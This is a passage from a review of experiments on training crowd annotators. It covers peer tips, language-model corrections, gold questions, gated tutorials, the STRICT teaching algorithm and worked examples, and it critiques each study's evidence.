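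Reviewing others' work should be compared with doing more of the task, because both take paid time and give workers practice with the material. Reviewers also have to apply the standard for good work deliberately, and they see mistakes they might otherwise make, which could help them even when their reviews are poor. Nangia and colleagues' crowd graders agreed too little to replace experts, but a requester could still have workers review each other as training and ignore the grades.

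However, Chiang, Kasunic and Savage (2018) point out in *Crowd Coach* that some workers in earlier studies of peer review and discussion had to spend 25 percent more time writing, reading and digesting advice. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed price per task, so they earned less per hour while they learned unless the requester paid for the extra time.

The result for teams may not apply to work done alone. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) found that conversation between paired workers improved the work they did together but had limited effect on the work each later did alone. Researchers have also tested reviewing by having workers validate one another's solutions to web-search problems.

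### Short tips from other workers

Chiang and colleagues wanted workers to help each other without the long reviews. Their system, Crowd Coach, was a browser extension through which Mechanical Turk workers could leave tips of up to 100 characters on how to do a type of task. Other workers voted the tips up or down, and votes counted for more if they came from experienced workers or from those who usually agreed with the rest. The system showed people doing that type of task the highest-rated tips, along with some new ones that still needed votes.

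Like worked examples, these tips are instruction rather than feedback, because a transcriber who keeps mishearing the same word would get the same tips as one who makes no mistakes.

The researchers tested the system on 90 novices who had each completed fewer than 100 tasks on Mechanical Turk. A trial transcription ensured that they started with similar speed and accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 30 workers to each of three groups. The first got no tips, the second got tips chosen at random, and the third got the tips that other workers had rated highest. Everyone transcribed the same three recordings of about 28 seconds each, for 60 cents a recording.

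Workers with the highest-rated tips took on average 30 percent less time than workers without tips and 35 percent less than workers with random tips. Attrition can hardly explain this, since 25 or 26 people finished in every group. The comparison with random tips shows that the speedup depended on the quality of the tips.

The evidence on quality is much less clear. Chiang and colleagues measured accuracy by the share of words that workers got wrong. The group with the highest-rated tips was the most accurate, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09), so the experiment gives no firm reason to expect fewer errors. They conclude that workers became faster without sacrificing accuracy. This is a fair reading, since accuracy rose if anything, but with about 25 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

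The experiment also does not show that workers learned to transcribe faster, because the tips were available throughout and workers did not transcribe a final recording without them. Some of the gain may have come from better tools, which can speed people up at once without improving their skill. When the researchers later released the system to 179 workers for about two weeks, the tips with the most votes tended to recommend software, such as an extension that highlights important words in a survey.

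Few of the 363 tips that workers wrote in that release were about labeling. There were 139 about surveys, 25 about sorting items into categories and 21 about labeling images. Many dealt with using Mechanical Turk, such as which requesters to look out for. Such advice may raise a worker's income, but it does not help with labeling questions such as whether beans contain carbohydrate.

### Corrections written by language models

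A language model could give every annotator an immediate correction with an explanation, as the dietitian did, at very little cost per answer. Companies have begun to use models in roughly this way. But no published experiment seems to have given model-written corrections to a random half of the annotators and then tested everyone without corrections.

*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber's data-labeling business in which a language model checks annotators' labels while they are still working. The model breaks the written procedures for a task into single rules, sorts the rules by complexity and checks the labels against them. On an artificial test set, the system had an F1 score of 0.749. F1 combines the share of the system's warnings that are justified with the share of real errors it catches. If those two shares were equal, about a quarter of the warnings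 would be false alarms and the system would miss about a quarter of the errors.

In real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82 percent of the errors that the system flagged, which probably improved the labels. But there was no comparison group, and some of the accepted changes may have been wrong, because annotators who are rushed or unsure may simply defer to the system. The figure also doesn't measure whether annotators make fewer errors on later items. To test this, the company could turn off the warnings for a random selection of items and count how many errors remain as annotators gain experience.

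Annotators' tendency to give in is a concern. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labeled data for subjective tasks, some of them with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. Models also scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from unaided annotators. The annotators saw the suggestions before answering, whereas corrections come afterwards, and people may defend an answer more firmly once they have committed to it. Still, a requester who measures success by how often annotators agree with the model could mistake deference for learning.

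Li, Powell and Hammond (2025), in *It's Not Just Labeling*, propose that annotators draw freehand outlines around objects in an image and get comments on them from a language model. They tested the comments on computer-generated outlines, without human annotators. The annotation tool that Rosenthal and colleagues used at IBM also gives automatic hints, for instance when an annotator has made few edits to a chatbot's draft answer. Both groups in their study used the tool, so the study can't show whether the hints helped.

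Model-written corrections also have a limitation that the dietitian's did not. If a model can reliably tell right labels from wrong ones, the requester can usually take the labels from the model and may not need annotators. Requesters need people most for the items that models get wrong, and corrections on those items could be as misleading as the verdicts on nuts. Checking whether annotators followed written rules is a more promising use, because a model may detect a skipped step even when it could not have produced the label itself.

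## Gold questions that correct mistakes, and how to choose them

Most studies that used gold questions to correct workers also used them to exclude weak ones. The few comparisons that come close to separating these two effects suggest that corrections raise accuracy modestly and that excluding weak workers accounts for much of the larger gains. The choice of gold questions also matters because workers learn from them both the rules of the task and how often to expect each answer.

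### Gold-question training in 2010

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes how CrowdFlower combined training and exclusion in a task for a large online retailer. Three of the paper's four authors worked at CrowdFlower. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a shopper's search query with a product from the results and chose one of four labels. For the query "iphone", an iPhone was "Matching", while an iPhone case was "Not Matching" because it was related but not what the shopper most likely wanted. "Off Topic" was for unrelated products, such as a car with an iPod connection for the query "iPod", and "Spam" was for advertising or pornography.

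The training went as follows:

1. New workers took an entry test of 20 gold questions. Software told them about their mistakes, and they could earn money only if they passed.
2. During the paid work, they got five hidden gold questions for every 20 ordinary ones.
3. After a wrong answer to a gold question, they saw the right answer and the reason for it.
4. The software kept track of each worker's accuracy on the gold questions. If it fell too low, the worker got a warning and advice to reread the instructions.
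5. Workers whose accuracy stayed low could not continue.

Le and colleagues expected many workers to skip the instructions and look at them only after making an error. Corrections would then reach workers when they had a reason to read the instructions.

The experiment compared five versions of the task, each with a different mix of gold questions. The company ran them at the same time and randomly divided 255 arriving workers among them. Instructions, pay and ordinary items were the same in all versions. The correct answer was "Not Matching" for 82.67 percent of the ordinary search results and for 8 to 84 percent of the gold questions, depending on the version.

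| | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Mix 3 | Mix 4 | Mix 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions: "Matching" | 72.7% | 58.0% | 45.3% | 34.7% | 12.7% |
| Gold questions: "Not Matching" | 8.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 56.0% | 84.0% |
| Gold questions: "Off Topic" | 19.3% | 18.0% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% |
| Workers who took the entry test | 26 | 25 | 27 | 50 | 21 |
| Workers who passed it | 19 | 18 | 25 | 37 | 17 |
| Mean accuracy of individual workers | 0.690 | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
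| "Not Matching" results labeled correctly | 70.4% | 71.4% | 77.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

Individual accuracy rose steadily as the gold questions came to resemble the ordinary items. But even the best group was right only 79.0 percent of the time, while labeling everything "Not Matching" would have been right 82.67 percent of the time. The requester got better labels by taking the majority of five answers per result. With majority voting, the most balanced mix, mix 3, was the most accurate at 87.67 percent, compared with 85 percent for mix 5.

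The two decimal places overstate how certain these differences are. Only 116 of the 255 workers passed the entry test, so each mix was tested on a few dozen people at most, and Le and colleagues report no significance tests. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 600 results. If that was its size, the majority vote was right on about 16 more results with mix 3 than with mix 5.

### What the mix of answers teaches

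A worker who is unsure about an item will tend to guess the label that has been right most often. Suppose a search for "epiphone guitar" returns a guitar strap and a worker doesn't know whether accessories count. Under mix 1, nearly three-quarters of the gold answers have been "Matching", so the worker guesses "Matching" and is wrong. Under mix 5, the same worker guesses "Not Matching" and is right without having learned anything about accessories. Some workers probably also expected mostly "Matching" items from the start, since about 80 percent of the items in earlier runs had been "Matching".

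Workers' accuracy on the three labels other than "Not Matching", the common label, was about 62 percent for mix 1 and 61 percent for mix 5, estimated roughly from the published figures. The ten-point rise in individual accuracy therefore came entirely from "Not Matching" results.

Expectation is probably not the only reason. If workers had only become more inclined to answer "Not Matching", they would also have given that label wrongly more often. By the same rough calculation, this error rose only slightly, from 34 percent of the other results under mix 1 to 37 percent under mix 5. Workers under mix 5 may also have learned the rule about accessories better, because they met it more often. An entry test of 20 items contained on average 17 "Not Matching" items under mix 5 but fewer than two under mix 1. The test could also have admitted workers who were already good at whichever label it mostly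 contained.

Majority voting changes which mix is best because it removes only errors that workers do not share. Workers usually outvote a mistake that only one of them makes, but five workers who have all learned to expect "Not Matching" tend to miss the same exceptions. Under the balanced mix, workers wrongly gave that label to only about 28 percent of the results that needed a different one, which probably explains why that mix did best under majority voting.

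A balanced mix also makes it easier to exclude dishonest workers. Le and colleagues observed that these workers look for the most common answer and then give it every time. A worker who did this would score 84 percent on the gold questions of mix 5, and so look like one of the better workers, but would score only 47 percent on those of mix 3. A requester who copies the real frequency of each label into the gold questions may therefore fail to catch these workers.

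The experiment cannot show that correcting workers helps, because all five groups got corrections. Workers who answered the same gold questions and faced the same exclusion rule, but never learned which of their answers were wrong, might have done just as well.

### Corrections compared with no corrections

Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015) compared trained and untrained workers in *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*. Each of the 1,200 workers did one of four kinds of task: finding information, detecting spam, judging the sentiment of a text or transcribing images. Some received training whenever they gave a wrong answer to a question with a known answer, others received it before the task, and the rest received none. Training improved performance by up to 5 percent and reduced completion time by up to 41 percent.

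Both figures are the best results across several comparisons, so the typical effect was smaller. Gadiraju and colleagues also report that training eliminated malicious workers, which helps requesters but means the trained groups may have improved partly by losing their worst members.

The corrections were also unusually frequent. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues point out in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that the 2015 experiment treated every question as a gold question. A requester who already knew every answer would not need to buy labels. With one gold question in five, as at CrowdFlower, workers who made the same number of mistakes would get about a fifth as many corrections, and the gain might be even smaller.

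In 2021, Hettiachchi and colleagues ran a more realistic comparison, in which Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around every face in a photograph. Each of the 140 photographs had one to 14 faces, and workers became less accurate as the number of faces rose. For workers in the feedback condition, some photographs were gold questions. Right after submitting one, the worker saw the correct boxes next to their own, how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, and how accurate each remaining box was.

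The researchers measured how well each worker's boxes overlapped the correct ones. The score for a face is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a missed face scores zero. The average was 73.7 percent without corrections and 75.5 percent with them. Five other methods, including higher pay for photographs with more faces and splitting a photograph among several workers, did not improve on the baseline, and four did significantly worse.

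The gain of 1.8 points is small, but excluding workers can explain less of it than in the CrowdFlower procedure. Everyone came from a pool of more than 8,000 workers who had already qualified for drawing boxes, and each condition used a separate part of the pool. The researchers added warnings and bonuses only in later versions. The best of these had a relative gain of about 7.5 percent over the baseline, but that gain can't be attributed to corrections alone.

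Some doubt remains even about the simple version. Only 24 workers supplied the baseline data, and the statistical test seems to treat every photograph as a separate observation, which exaggerates the certainty when one person labels many photographs. Workers in the feedback condition also knew that software was checking some of their answers, so they may have concentrated harder. They did not gain accuracy by working more slowly, since they spent 168 seconds per photograph and the baseline group spent 183. The experiment had no final set of photographs without corrections, so it did not measure how accurate workers were once the corrections stopped.

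### A tutorial with an exclusion rule

*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) reported a far larger improvement from a procedure that combined teaching with strict exclusion. Mechanical Turk workers read sentences that mentioned a person and a place, and marked whether, for example, the person was born, lived or died there. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to mark only what the sentence directly stated. If a sentence says that someone works in a city, marking the city as their home is an error, even though they probably live there.

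The researchers called their procedure gated instruction. It had three stages:

1. **Tutorial.** Workers read a definition of each relation and labeled practice sentences. They got immediate feedback with explanations and could not go on until they had corrected every mistake.
2. **Screening.** They answered five gold questions and saw the right answer after each error. Anyone who got most of them wrong had to leave.
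3. **Paid work.** They labeled batches of 20 sentences. The second, fourth and eighth batches each contained five gold questions, this time without corrections. Anyone who scored below 80 percent on their latest ten gold questions had to stop.

Liu and colleagues chose the gold questions by hand after studying workers' mistakes in a trial run. They wanted questions that workers would probably get wrong if they did not understand the criteria. After each batch, workers also saw how they had done on the gold questions so far and how much they had earned.

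The researchers compared the new labels with those that Angeli and colleagues had collected for the same sentences in an earlier project. Two of the researchers determined the right labels for 200 randomly chosen sentences. Precision, the share of marked relations that were right, was 0.77 with gated instruction and 0.50 in the earlier project. Recall, the share of true relations that workers marked, was 0.78 compared with 0.70. The earlier project had also removed workers who failed too many gold questions, though under a looser rule, and had taken the majority of five answers.

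The better labels also made better training data. Liu and colleagues trained a program to find the same relations in new text and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. The program scored 0.40 with automatically generated training data alone, 0.43 when they added the earlier project's labels for 10,000 sentences, and 0.47 when they instead added gated-instruction labels for the same sentences.

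Precision rose much more than recall, as one would expect if workers had learned not to mark relations that a sentence only suggests. But strict screening would also favor workers who already avoided marking such relations, because people who mark too much would fail the gold questions. Liu and colleagues never tested the tutorial or the exclusion rule on its own.

In a simple example, the exclusion rule alone could raise workers' average accuracy by about ten points. Suppose that half of the workers answer 90 percent of gold questions correctly and half answer 60 percent correctly, for an average of 75 percent. Workers must get at least eight of ten right to continue. About 93 percent of the stronger workers would pass, but only 17 percent of the weaker ones. After a single check, the remaining workers would average about 85 percent.

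### Selection with and without training

Scholman, Pyatkin and colleagues (2022), in *Design Choices in Crowdsourcing Discourse Relation Annotations*, came closer to separating training from selection. They recruited workers through Prolific to decide how two sentences were logically related, for example as cause and effect or as a contrast. Depending on the version of the task, workers either inserted a linking phrase between the sentences or turned one sentence into a question that the other answered. The researchers converted both kinds of response into standard labels and compared each item's majority label with expert labels.

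The three studies used different workers. In the first, workers were neither selected nor trained. In the second, workers qualified by matching the experts on more than 30 percent of the items in a recruitment task. They then took two training sessions of 20 items each and received an explanation whenever their answer differed from the expected one. In the third, workers were selected but had no training sessions.

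The table shows Cohen's kappa for the agreement between majority and expert labels on the same two Wikipedia texts in the first two studies.

| | Linking phrase, text on influenza | Linking phrase, text on emotions | Question, text on influenza | Question, text on emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither selection nor training | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection and training | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

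The improvement is large, but selection alone gave labels of comparable quality in the third study, which suggests that selection produced much of the gain in the second study too. The comparison cannot rule out a benefit from training, because Scholman and colleagues recruited the groups separately and did not randomly assign workers to them. They also say the selection-only procedure had an implicit learning component, so those workers may have learned something without formal lessons.

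Training was expensive because many workers left. Of 40 people who took the recruitment task for linking phrases, 30 qualified, 18 finished training and 10 completed all the later tasks. Each trained worker had received £9.98 before producing a usable label. Some also got a £2 bonus for finishing the training. So many left after receiving it that the researchers started paying it only at the end of the project.

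Trained workers later annotated one of the recruitment texts, an article about Lagos, which they had not seen. With linking phrases, individual workers agreed with the majority label 37 percent of the time at recruitment and 77 percent after selection and training. But the majority label agreed with the experts no better than before, with a kappa of 0.62 at recruitment and 0.56 afterward. For the question version, kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Majority voting can cancel many individual errors, so a requester who already buys ten answers per item may gain little from making each worker more consistent.

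Requesters who buy one answer per item have more to gain from training and screening workers. Liu and colleagues found that after gated instruction, a fixed budget was better spent on a single label per sentence than on majority votes, because the program learned more from many sentences with a few errors than from fewer sentences with cleaner labels. Training and screening can therefore pay for themselves by making repeated answers unnecessary.

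### Making gold questions from common errors

Gold questions take effort to write and become less useful with reuse. Workers can memorize the answers when they return to a task, or share them with each other. If the set is small, workers start to recognize the gold questions and answer them more carefully than the rest. A random sample of items also includes few that expose rare mistakes, so many corrections go to workers who already understand the point.

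Oleson, Sorokin, Le and colleagues (2011), in *Programmatic Gold*, addressed both problems by generating gold questions automatically. The method starts with items whose correct answers the requester knows and a list of common worker errors. Software then alters an item to reproduce one of the errors, so the requester also knows the answer to the altered item. The requester writes one explanation for each type of alteration, which is shown to every worker who misses that type of alteration.

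In the search task, for example, a program could take the query "iphone" and replace its result, an iPhone, with an iPhone case. The right label changes from "Matching" to "Not Matching", and the explanation is that a case is not a phone. The same rule works for cameras, guitars and other products with accessories, so it yields hundreds of different questions. Memorizing the answer for one product doesn't help workers with the next.

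Generating questions also lets the requester control the mix of answers. If only a few percent of real items are "Off Topic", a requester could pair queries with randomly chosen products to make as many examples as needed. But if most alterations turn a correct item into an incorrect one, workers will come to expect errors everywhere, just as they came to expect the most common label in the 2010 experiment. Artificial items may also look odd. A worker might notice that a product's picture does not fit its description and give the right answer without learning the intended rule.

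According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, the method raises the proportion of gold questions without raising costs. It is weaker evidence about learning, because Oleson and colleagues focused mainly on quality control and did not measure how much the corrections taught workers. Targeting common errors makes sense if workers learn from corrections at all, because an error made by half the workforce affects far more labels than one made by a single worker.

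### Choosing items with a model of the learner

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into an algorithm called STRICT in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*. It chooses a short sequence of images with known labels. The worker labels each image and then sees the correct label, without an explanation. The aim is to bring the worker's expected error below a chosen level with as few images as possible.

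The algorithm needs a model of how people learn. Singla and colleagues assume that a worker always has some rule in mind, such as "brightly colored insects are butterflies", and keeps it as long as it gives the right answers. When an image contradicts the rule, the worker picks at random from the same list of rules, which still includes the old one. Rules that have failed on earlier images are less likely to be picked, especially if they gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

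In mathematical terms, each rule h has a starting probability P₀(h), the chance that a worker begins with it. After the teaching images A, its weight is:

weight(h | A) = P₀(h) × the product of 1 / (1 + exp(α × c)) over all images in A that h gets wrong

Here c is the rule's confidence in its wrong answer, and α determines how strongly people respond to contradictions. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability that the worker now has that rule in mind. If α were infinite, a single contradiction would eliminate a rule for good. Older theories of teaching assumed this, but people misread images, forget them or cling to a favorite idea.

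Finding the smallest sufficient set of images is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The algorithm therefore works toward a simpler objective:

F(A) = the sum over all rules of [P₀(h) − weight(h | A)] × err(h)

The error err(h) is the share of teaching images that rule h gets wrong. F is high when the chosen images have greatly reduced the weight of rules that are both common and high in error. At each step, the algorithm tries every available image and adds the one that raises F the most. The algorithm is called greedy because it chooses the best next image without planning further ahead.

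To illustrate a step, suppose there are three rules for telling butterflies from moths, and the true one is that butterflies have club-shaped antennae. If α is 2 and every wrong answer has a confidence of 1, each contradiction multiplies a rule's weight by 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12.

| Rule for calling an insect a butterfly | Starting weight | Error | Weight after image A | Weight after images A and B |
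|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club-shaped antennae (correct) | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bright colors | 0.40 | 40% | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Slim body | 0.20 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.024 |

A worker's expected error before teaching is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.22, or 22 percent. The algorithm can choose from three images:

- Image A is a bright moth with a thick body, which contradicts only the color rule. It raises F by (0.40 − 0.048) × 0.40 = 0.141.
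- Image B is a bright butterfly with a thick body, which contradicts only the body rule. It raises F by (0.20 − 0.024) × 0.30 = 0.053.
- Image C is a bright, slim butterfly. All three rules get it right, so it raises F by nothing.

The algorithm picks image A, and the expected error falls to about 12 percent. Few workers still believe the color rule, so a second bright moth would add only 0.017, and the algorithm picks image B next. The expected error falls to about 6 percent. A random choice could easily have produced several images like C, which teach workers nothing because all three rules give the correct answer.

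The algorithm stops once F reaches the initial expected error minus the product of the correct rule's P₀ and the requester's tolerated error. For a tolerance of 10 percent, this threshold is 0.22 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.18. The two images bring F to 0.194, so the algorithm stops after them.

Singla and colleagues proved a limit on how many images the greedy rule needs. In the example, it needs at most about 3.2 times as many as the shortest sequence that would bring the error down to 2 percent. The guarantee applies to simulated learners who behave as the model assumes, so they also tested the algorithm on people.

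### Tests of the algorithm on workers

The three tests on Mechanical Turk used yes-or-no questions about images. In the first, 780 workers learned to recognize an invented insect by its large head in a contrasting color. In the second, 300 workers distinguished butterflies from moths. In the third, 520 workers learned to tell the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, from two similar species.

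The researchers knew the relevant features of the invented insects because they had drawn them. For the butterflies, they first had 60 other workers label 160 images, and software inferred from the answers what rule each worker seemed to be using. For the woodpeckers, they built 339 candidate rules from an existing dataset's descriptions of features such as crown color.

Some workers learned from images chosen by STRICT, others from images chosen at random or by an algorithm based on the older theory, and the rest received no teaching. The teaching sequences varied in length. All workers then classified 10 or 16 new images without corrections, so the tests measured unassisted accuracy, but only right after teaching.

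In all three tasks, workers taught with STRICT were more accurate than workers who got no teaching. The p-values were below 0.001 for the insects and woodpeckers and 0.01 for the butterflies. Accuracy also rose with the length of the teaching. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the insect result, because nobody can learn the names of invented species from unlabeled pictures.

The evidence that careful selection beats random selection is weaker. STRICT did better than random images in every task, but the p-value was 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers, and Singla and colleagues give none for the butterflies. The tests compared group averages at each sequence length, so each test rests on only a few pairs of numbers. A random set of gold questions with corrections may be good enough for many requesters, since using STRICT requires someone to compile a list of plausible wrong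 rules.

STRICT did significantly better than the algorithm based on the older theory on both insects and woodpeckers. The older algorithm started with difficult images, on the assumption that workers would draw every logical consequence from them, while STRICT started with easy images and moved on to harder ones. This order follows from the model, because workers using a bad rule are most confident in their wrong answers on clear cases, and correcting those answers is most likely to make them abandon the rule.

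STRICT fixes its sequence in advance, so it shows the bright moth even to a worker who never believed the color rule. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) describes an interactive alternative for tasks with more than two categories. The researchers tested it on Mechanical Turk, where they randomly assigned teaching strategies and paid a bonus for high scores on the final test. They rejected participants who took less than three seconds per image in that test. This removes people who click at random, but it could also favor a strategy that bores or confuses people into rushing, because the results would exclude its weakest learners.

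The same paper notes that participants in teaching experiments usually know nothing about the subject, whereas workers in ordinary labeling tasks already know the concepts well. A person who has never heard of an insect species can learn a lot from ten corrected pictures, but someone who marks faces in photographs already knows what a face is. This may be one reason why corrections improved the face boxes by less than two points.

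## Worked examples compared with practice, gold questions and peer review

Crowd workers who first spent about two minutes reading two expert solutions answered hard web-search questions more accurately than workers who got no training. This result comes from *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), the most direct comparison of worked examples with other training. The paper gives good evidence that examples are better than no training, but the ranking of the other methods is much less certain, partly because about three-quarters of the workers assigned to practice or gold questions left before answering any test questions.

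### The worked-example effect

Beginners often learn more from studying solved problems than from solving the same problems themselves. Educational psychologists call this the worked-example effect, and Sweller and Cooper described it for algebra in 1985. The usual explanation is that beginners have no method yet, so they try one step after another, and keeping track of these attempts takes up most of the attention they need to notice a general pattern. They can therefore reach the right answer and still not know how to solve the next equation. Someone reading a solution can concentrate on why each step follows from the last.

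Zhu and colleagues' result for reviewing in crowd work looks similar, but their tasks were creative and had no correct answers. Doroudi and colleagues asked whether examples and reviewing would also help with questions that have one right answer but many ways to reach it.

### The web-search experiment

The researchers adapted questions from the search-puzzle site A Google a Day, choosing ones that usually took several searches. One training question required workers to identify a story by Jorge Luis Borges as a step toward the answer. Workers had to give an answer and write down every step they took, including the pages they visited and the attempts that failed. They earned between $0.50 and $1.50 per question, depending on whether the answer was right and how complete the written steps were.

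Workers on Mechanical Turk were assigned in rotation to five groups as they accepted the job:

- The control group got no training.
- The practice group answered two extra questions first, without knowing that these were for training.
- The gold-question group answered the same two questions, and after each one saw the correct answer and an expert's written solution.
- The example group read the two expert solutions without trying the questions. Workers had to stay on each solution for at least 30 seconds and got 10 cents for reading it.
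- The validation group judged two solutions that other workers had written for the same questions, at 50 cents each. They saw the answer, the steps and the failed attempts, and answered questions about the quality of the work.

Everyone then answered the same five new questions in random order, with no corrections. The researchers chose two training items after a pilot in which some workers thought it unreasonable to read three examples before starting.

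| | Control | Practice | Gold questions | Expert examples | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who started | 397 | 372 | 372 | 362 | 369 |
| Answered at least one test question | 53% | 25% | 26% | 52% | 44% |
| Answered all five | 38% | 19% | 19% | 39% | 29% |
| Accuracy per test question | 48% | 54% | 51% | 61% | 55% |
| Mean accuracy of workers who answered all five | 50% | 55% | 52% | 61% | 56% |
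| Minutes per test question | 8.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Average payment for training | $0.00 | $2.43 | $2.44 | $0.20 | $1.00 |

Expert examples raised accuracy per question by 13 points, which removed a quarter of the errors. Doroudi and colleagues compared each of the four trained groups with the control group. After they corrected for the four comparisons, only the example group was significantly more accurate both per question and per worker. The validation group was significantly more accurate per question but not per worker. The per-question test treats every answer as independent, as the researchers acknowledge, so the evidence for validation is weaker than it looks. Neither practice nor gold questions produced a significant gain.

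These tests do not show that examples work better than the other kinds of training. The difference between examples and validation was not significant, and the paper does not directly test examples against gold questions. The published averages allow a rough test. Among workers who answered all five questions, the example group was 9 points more accurate than the gold-question group, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.5 to 15.5 points. This favors examples, but less clearly because five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, which makes it more likely that some difference this large would arise by chance.

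### Who left, and how much it matters

Attrition hardly affects the comparison between examples and no training, because almost the same share of each group finished. The share was slightly larger in the example group. Excluding those extra finishers would change the 11-point difference among finishers to about 10 if they were the group's best workers, or about 12 if they were its worst. This assumes that reading the examples did not drive away anyone who would otherwise have finished, which is plausible because it took only two minutes.

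Dropout could bias the comparison between examples and gold questions much more, because the share of workers who finished was twice as high in the example group. Here, David Lee's method compares the gold-question group with the best half of the example group's finishers, then with the worst half. If accuracy roughly follows a bell curve, the best half averaged about 82 percent and the worst half about 40 percent. The gold-question group averaged 52 percent, so the effect of examples is between −12 and +30 percentage points. The extremes are unlikely, but ruling out a tie would require more information about the workers who left.

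When workers quit, the requester gets fewer correct answers. For every 100 workers who started, those who finished gave about 118 correct test answers after reading examples, 94 with no training and 50 after gold questions. Part of this difference comes from the length of the session. Workers seem to have spent about 21 minutes on the two gold questions, 10 on validation and less than 2 on the examples, based on total time minus time spent on the test.

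The $2.43 paid for practice also buys the requester two ordinary answers, which may be worth having, whereas the $2.44 paid for gold questions buys only training. Showing examples costs little, but somebody has to write them, and Doroudi and colleagues point out that many requesters do not know how to solve their own hard tasks.

### What the examples taught

Workers who had read examples spent more than a minute longer on each test question than the control group and wrote longer accounts of their steps. The expert solutions were long, at 1,271 and 1,999 characters, and may simply have shown workers how thorough to be. In the exit survey, workers in the example group rated their training 4.08 out of 5 for helping them understand the task but only 3.25 for improving their general search ability. The practice group rated its training higher for search ability, at 3.44.

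So the gain may have come partly from effort, though it appeared on new questions answered without help. The longer written accounts cannot explain it, because accuracy depended only on the final answer. Separating skill from thoroughness would require an experiment that gave another group a long example on an unrelated subject, or fixed the time allowed per question.

### Why the gold questions did so poorly

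The gold-question group did worse than the example group, even though it saw the same expert solutions and had tried the questions first. Separating the wrong answers into intermediate answers and other errors helps explain this. Most of the questions had to be solved in parts, and a common mistake was to submit the answer to one part, such as the title of the Borges story, as the final answer. Doroudi and colleagues identified these intermediate answers for four of the five test questions and reported their share of the wrong answers. Combining those shares with the accuracy figures gives the following averages for the four questions.

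| Share of all answers | Control | Practice | Gold questions | Expert examples | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 56% | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| Intermediate answer | 20% | 15% | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Other wrong answer | 30% | 29% | 33% | 22% | 28% |

Gold questions halved the number of intermediate answers but did not reduce the other errors. Worked examples reduced both kinds. A worker who submits the title of a story and then sees that the question asked for something further will probably read the next question to the end, but may take no interest in how the expert chose search terms.

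The table also shows that gold questions did about as well as practice and validation on these four questions. They ranked last among the kinds of training because of the remaining question, which asked for the three-word name of a freeway. Only 26 percent of the gold-question group got it right, compared with 43 percent of the control group and about 50 percent of each of the other trained groups. Five questions are a small sample of possible searches, and with a different question in its place, the paper might have reported gold questions as a modest success.

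Doroudi and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory that Kluger and DeNisi published in 1996 alongside a review of experiments on feedback. The theory holds that people have limited attention, and that feedback changes behavior only by directing that attention to a gap between what they did and what was expected. Students who get homework back with full solutions tend to look at the problems they got wrong and skip the rest. Likewise, a worker who got a gold question wrong would notice the specific mistake, while one who got it right would see no gap and might not read the solution at all. The worker who got it right might also conclude that less effort would do. Many freeways have three-word names, so a worker in a hurry could easily submit the first one that seemed to fit.

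The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they present it as a case study outside their main hypotheses. It fits the fall in intermediate answers well. The part about reduced effort is more doubtful. The practice group received no feedback and worked just as fast on the test questions, yet 49 percent of them got the freeway question right. If speed were the whole problem, practice should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

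Workers in the gold-question group may also have read the corrections less carefully. The example group was paid to read the solutions and could not skip them for 30 seconds, whereas the gold-question group was neither paid nor required to read the corrections. Its members had also just spent around ten minutes on each question and may have wanted to move on. Asking workers how the expert's approach differed from their own, as Doroudi and colleagues suggest, would be a fairer test of gold questions. There is some evidence that this could work. In a 2015 web search experiment by Harvey, Hauff and Elsweiler, which they cite, crowd workers who saw better search queries than their own later wrote better queries.

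Mamykina and colleagues' meal labelers did learn from corrections, and the workers who drew boxes around faces for Hettiachchi and colleagues learned a little. In both tasks, a correction shows nearly everything there is to know about the error. A worker who learns which nutrients beans contain can apply that to later meals with beans, but the answer to one search puzzle doesn't help with the next. In pilots of *Cicero* (2018), a system in which workers argue with each other about labels, removing workers who failed gold questions did not teach the others the rules of a complex task. *Cicero* then used a gated tutorial much like that of Liu and colleagues, except that workers who failed could retry a limited number of times.

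### Validating other workers' solutions

Since expert solutions can be hard to get, Doroudi and colleagues also looked for ways to make validation more useful. They examined which features of the solutions validated in the first experiment predicted the validating workers' later accuracy. Of the features they tried, only the length of the written steps mattered (a correlation of 0.46). Whether the solution had reached the right answer made no clear difference. Workers may well learn more from a detailed account of a search that ended in a wrong answer than from a brief account of one that succeeded.

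Software can measure a solution's length without knowing the answer, which is convenient for requesters, so the second experiment added a length filter. Workers in the filtered group first validated a solution of fewer than 800 characters and then one of at least 800. The researchers chose this order because it had looked best in the earlier data, which contained few cases of workers seeing two long solutions. It also meant that every solution, short or long, could be checked.

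| | Expert examples | Unfiltered validation | Filtered validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who started | 310 | 330 | 314 |
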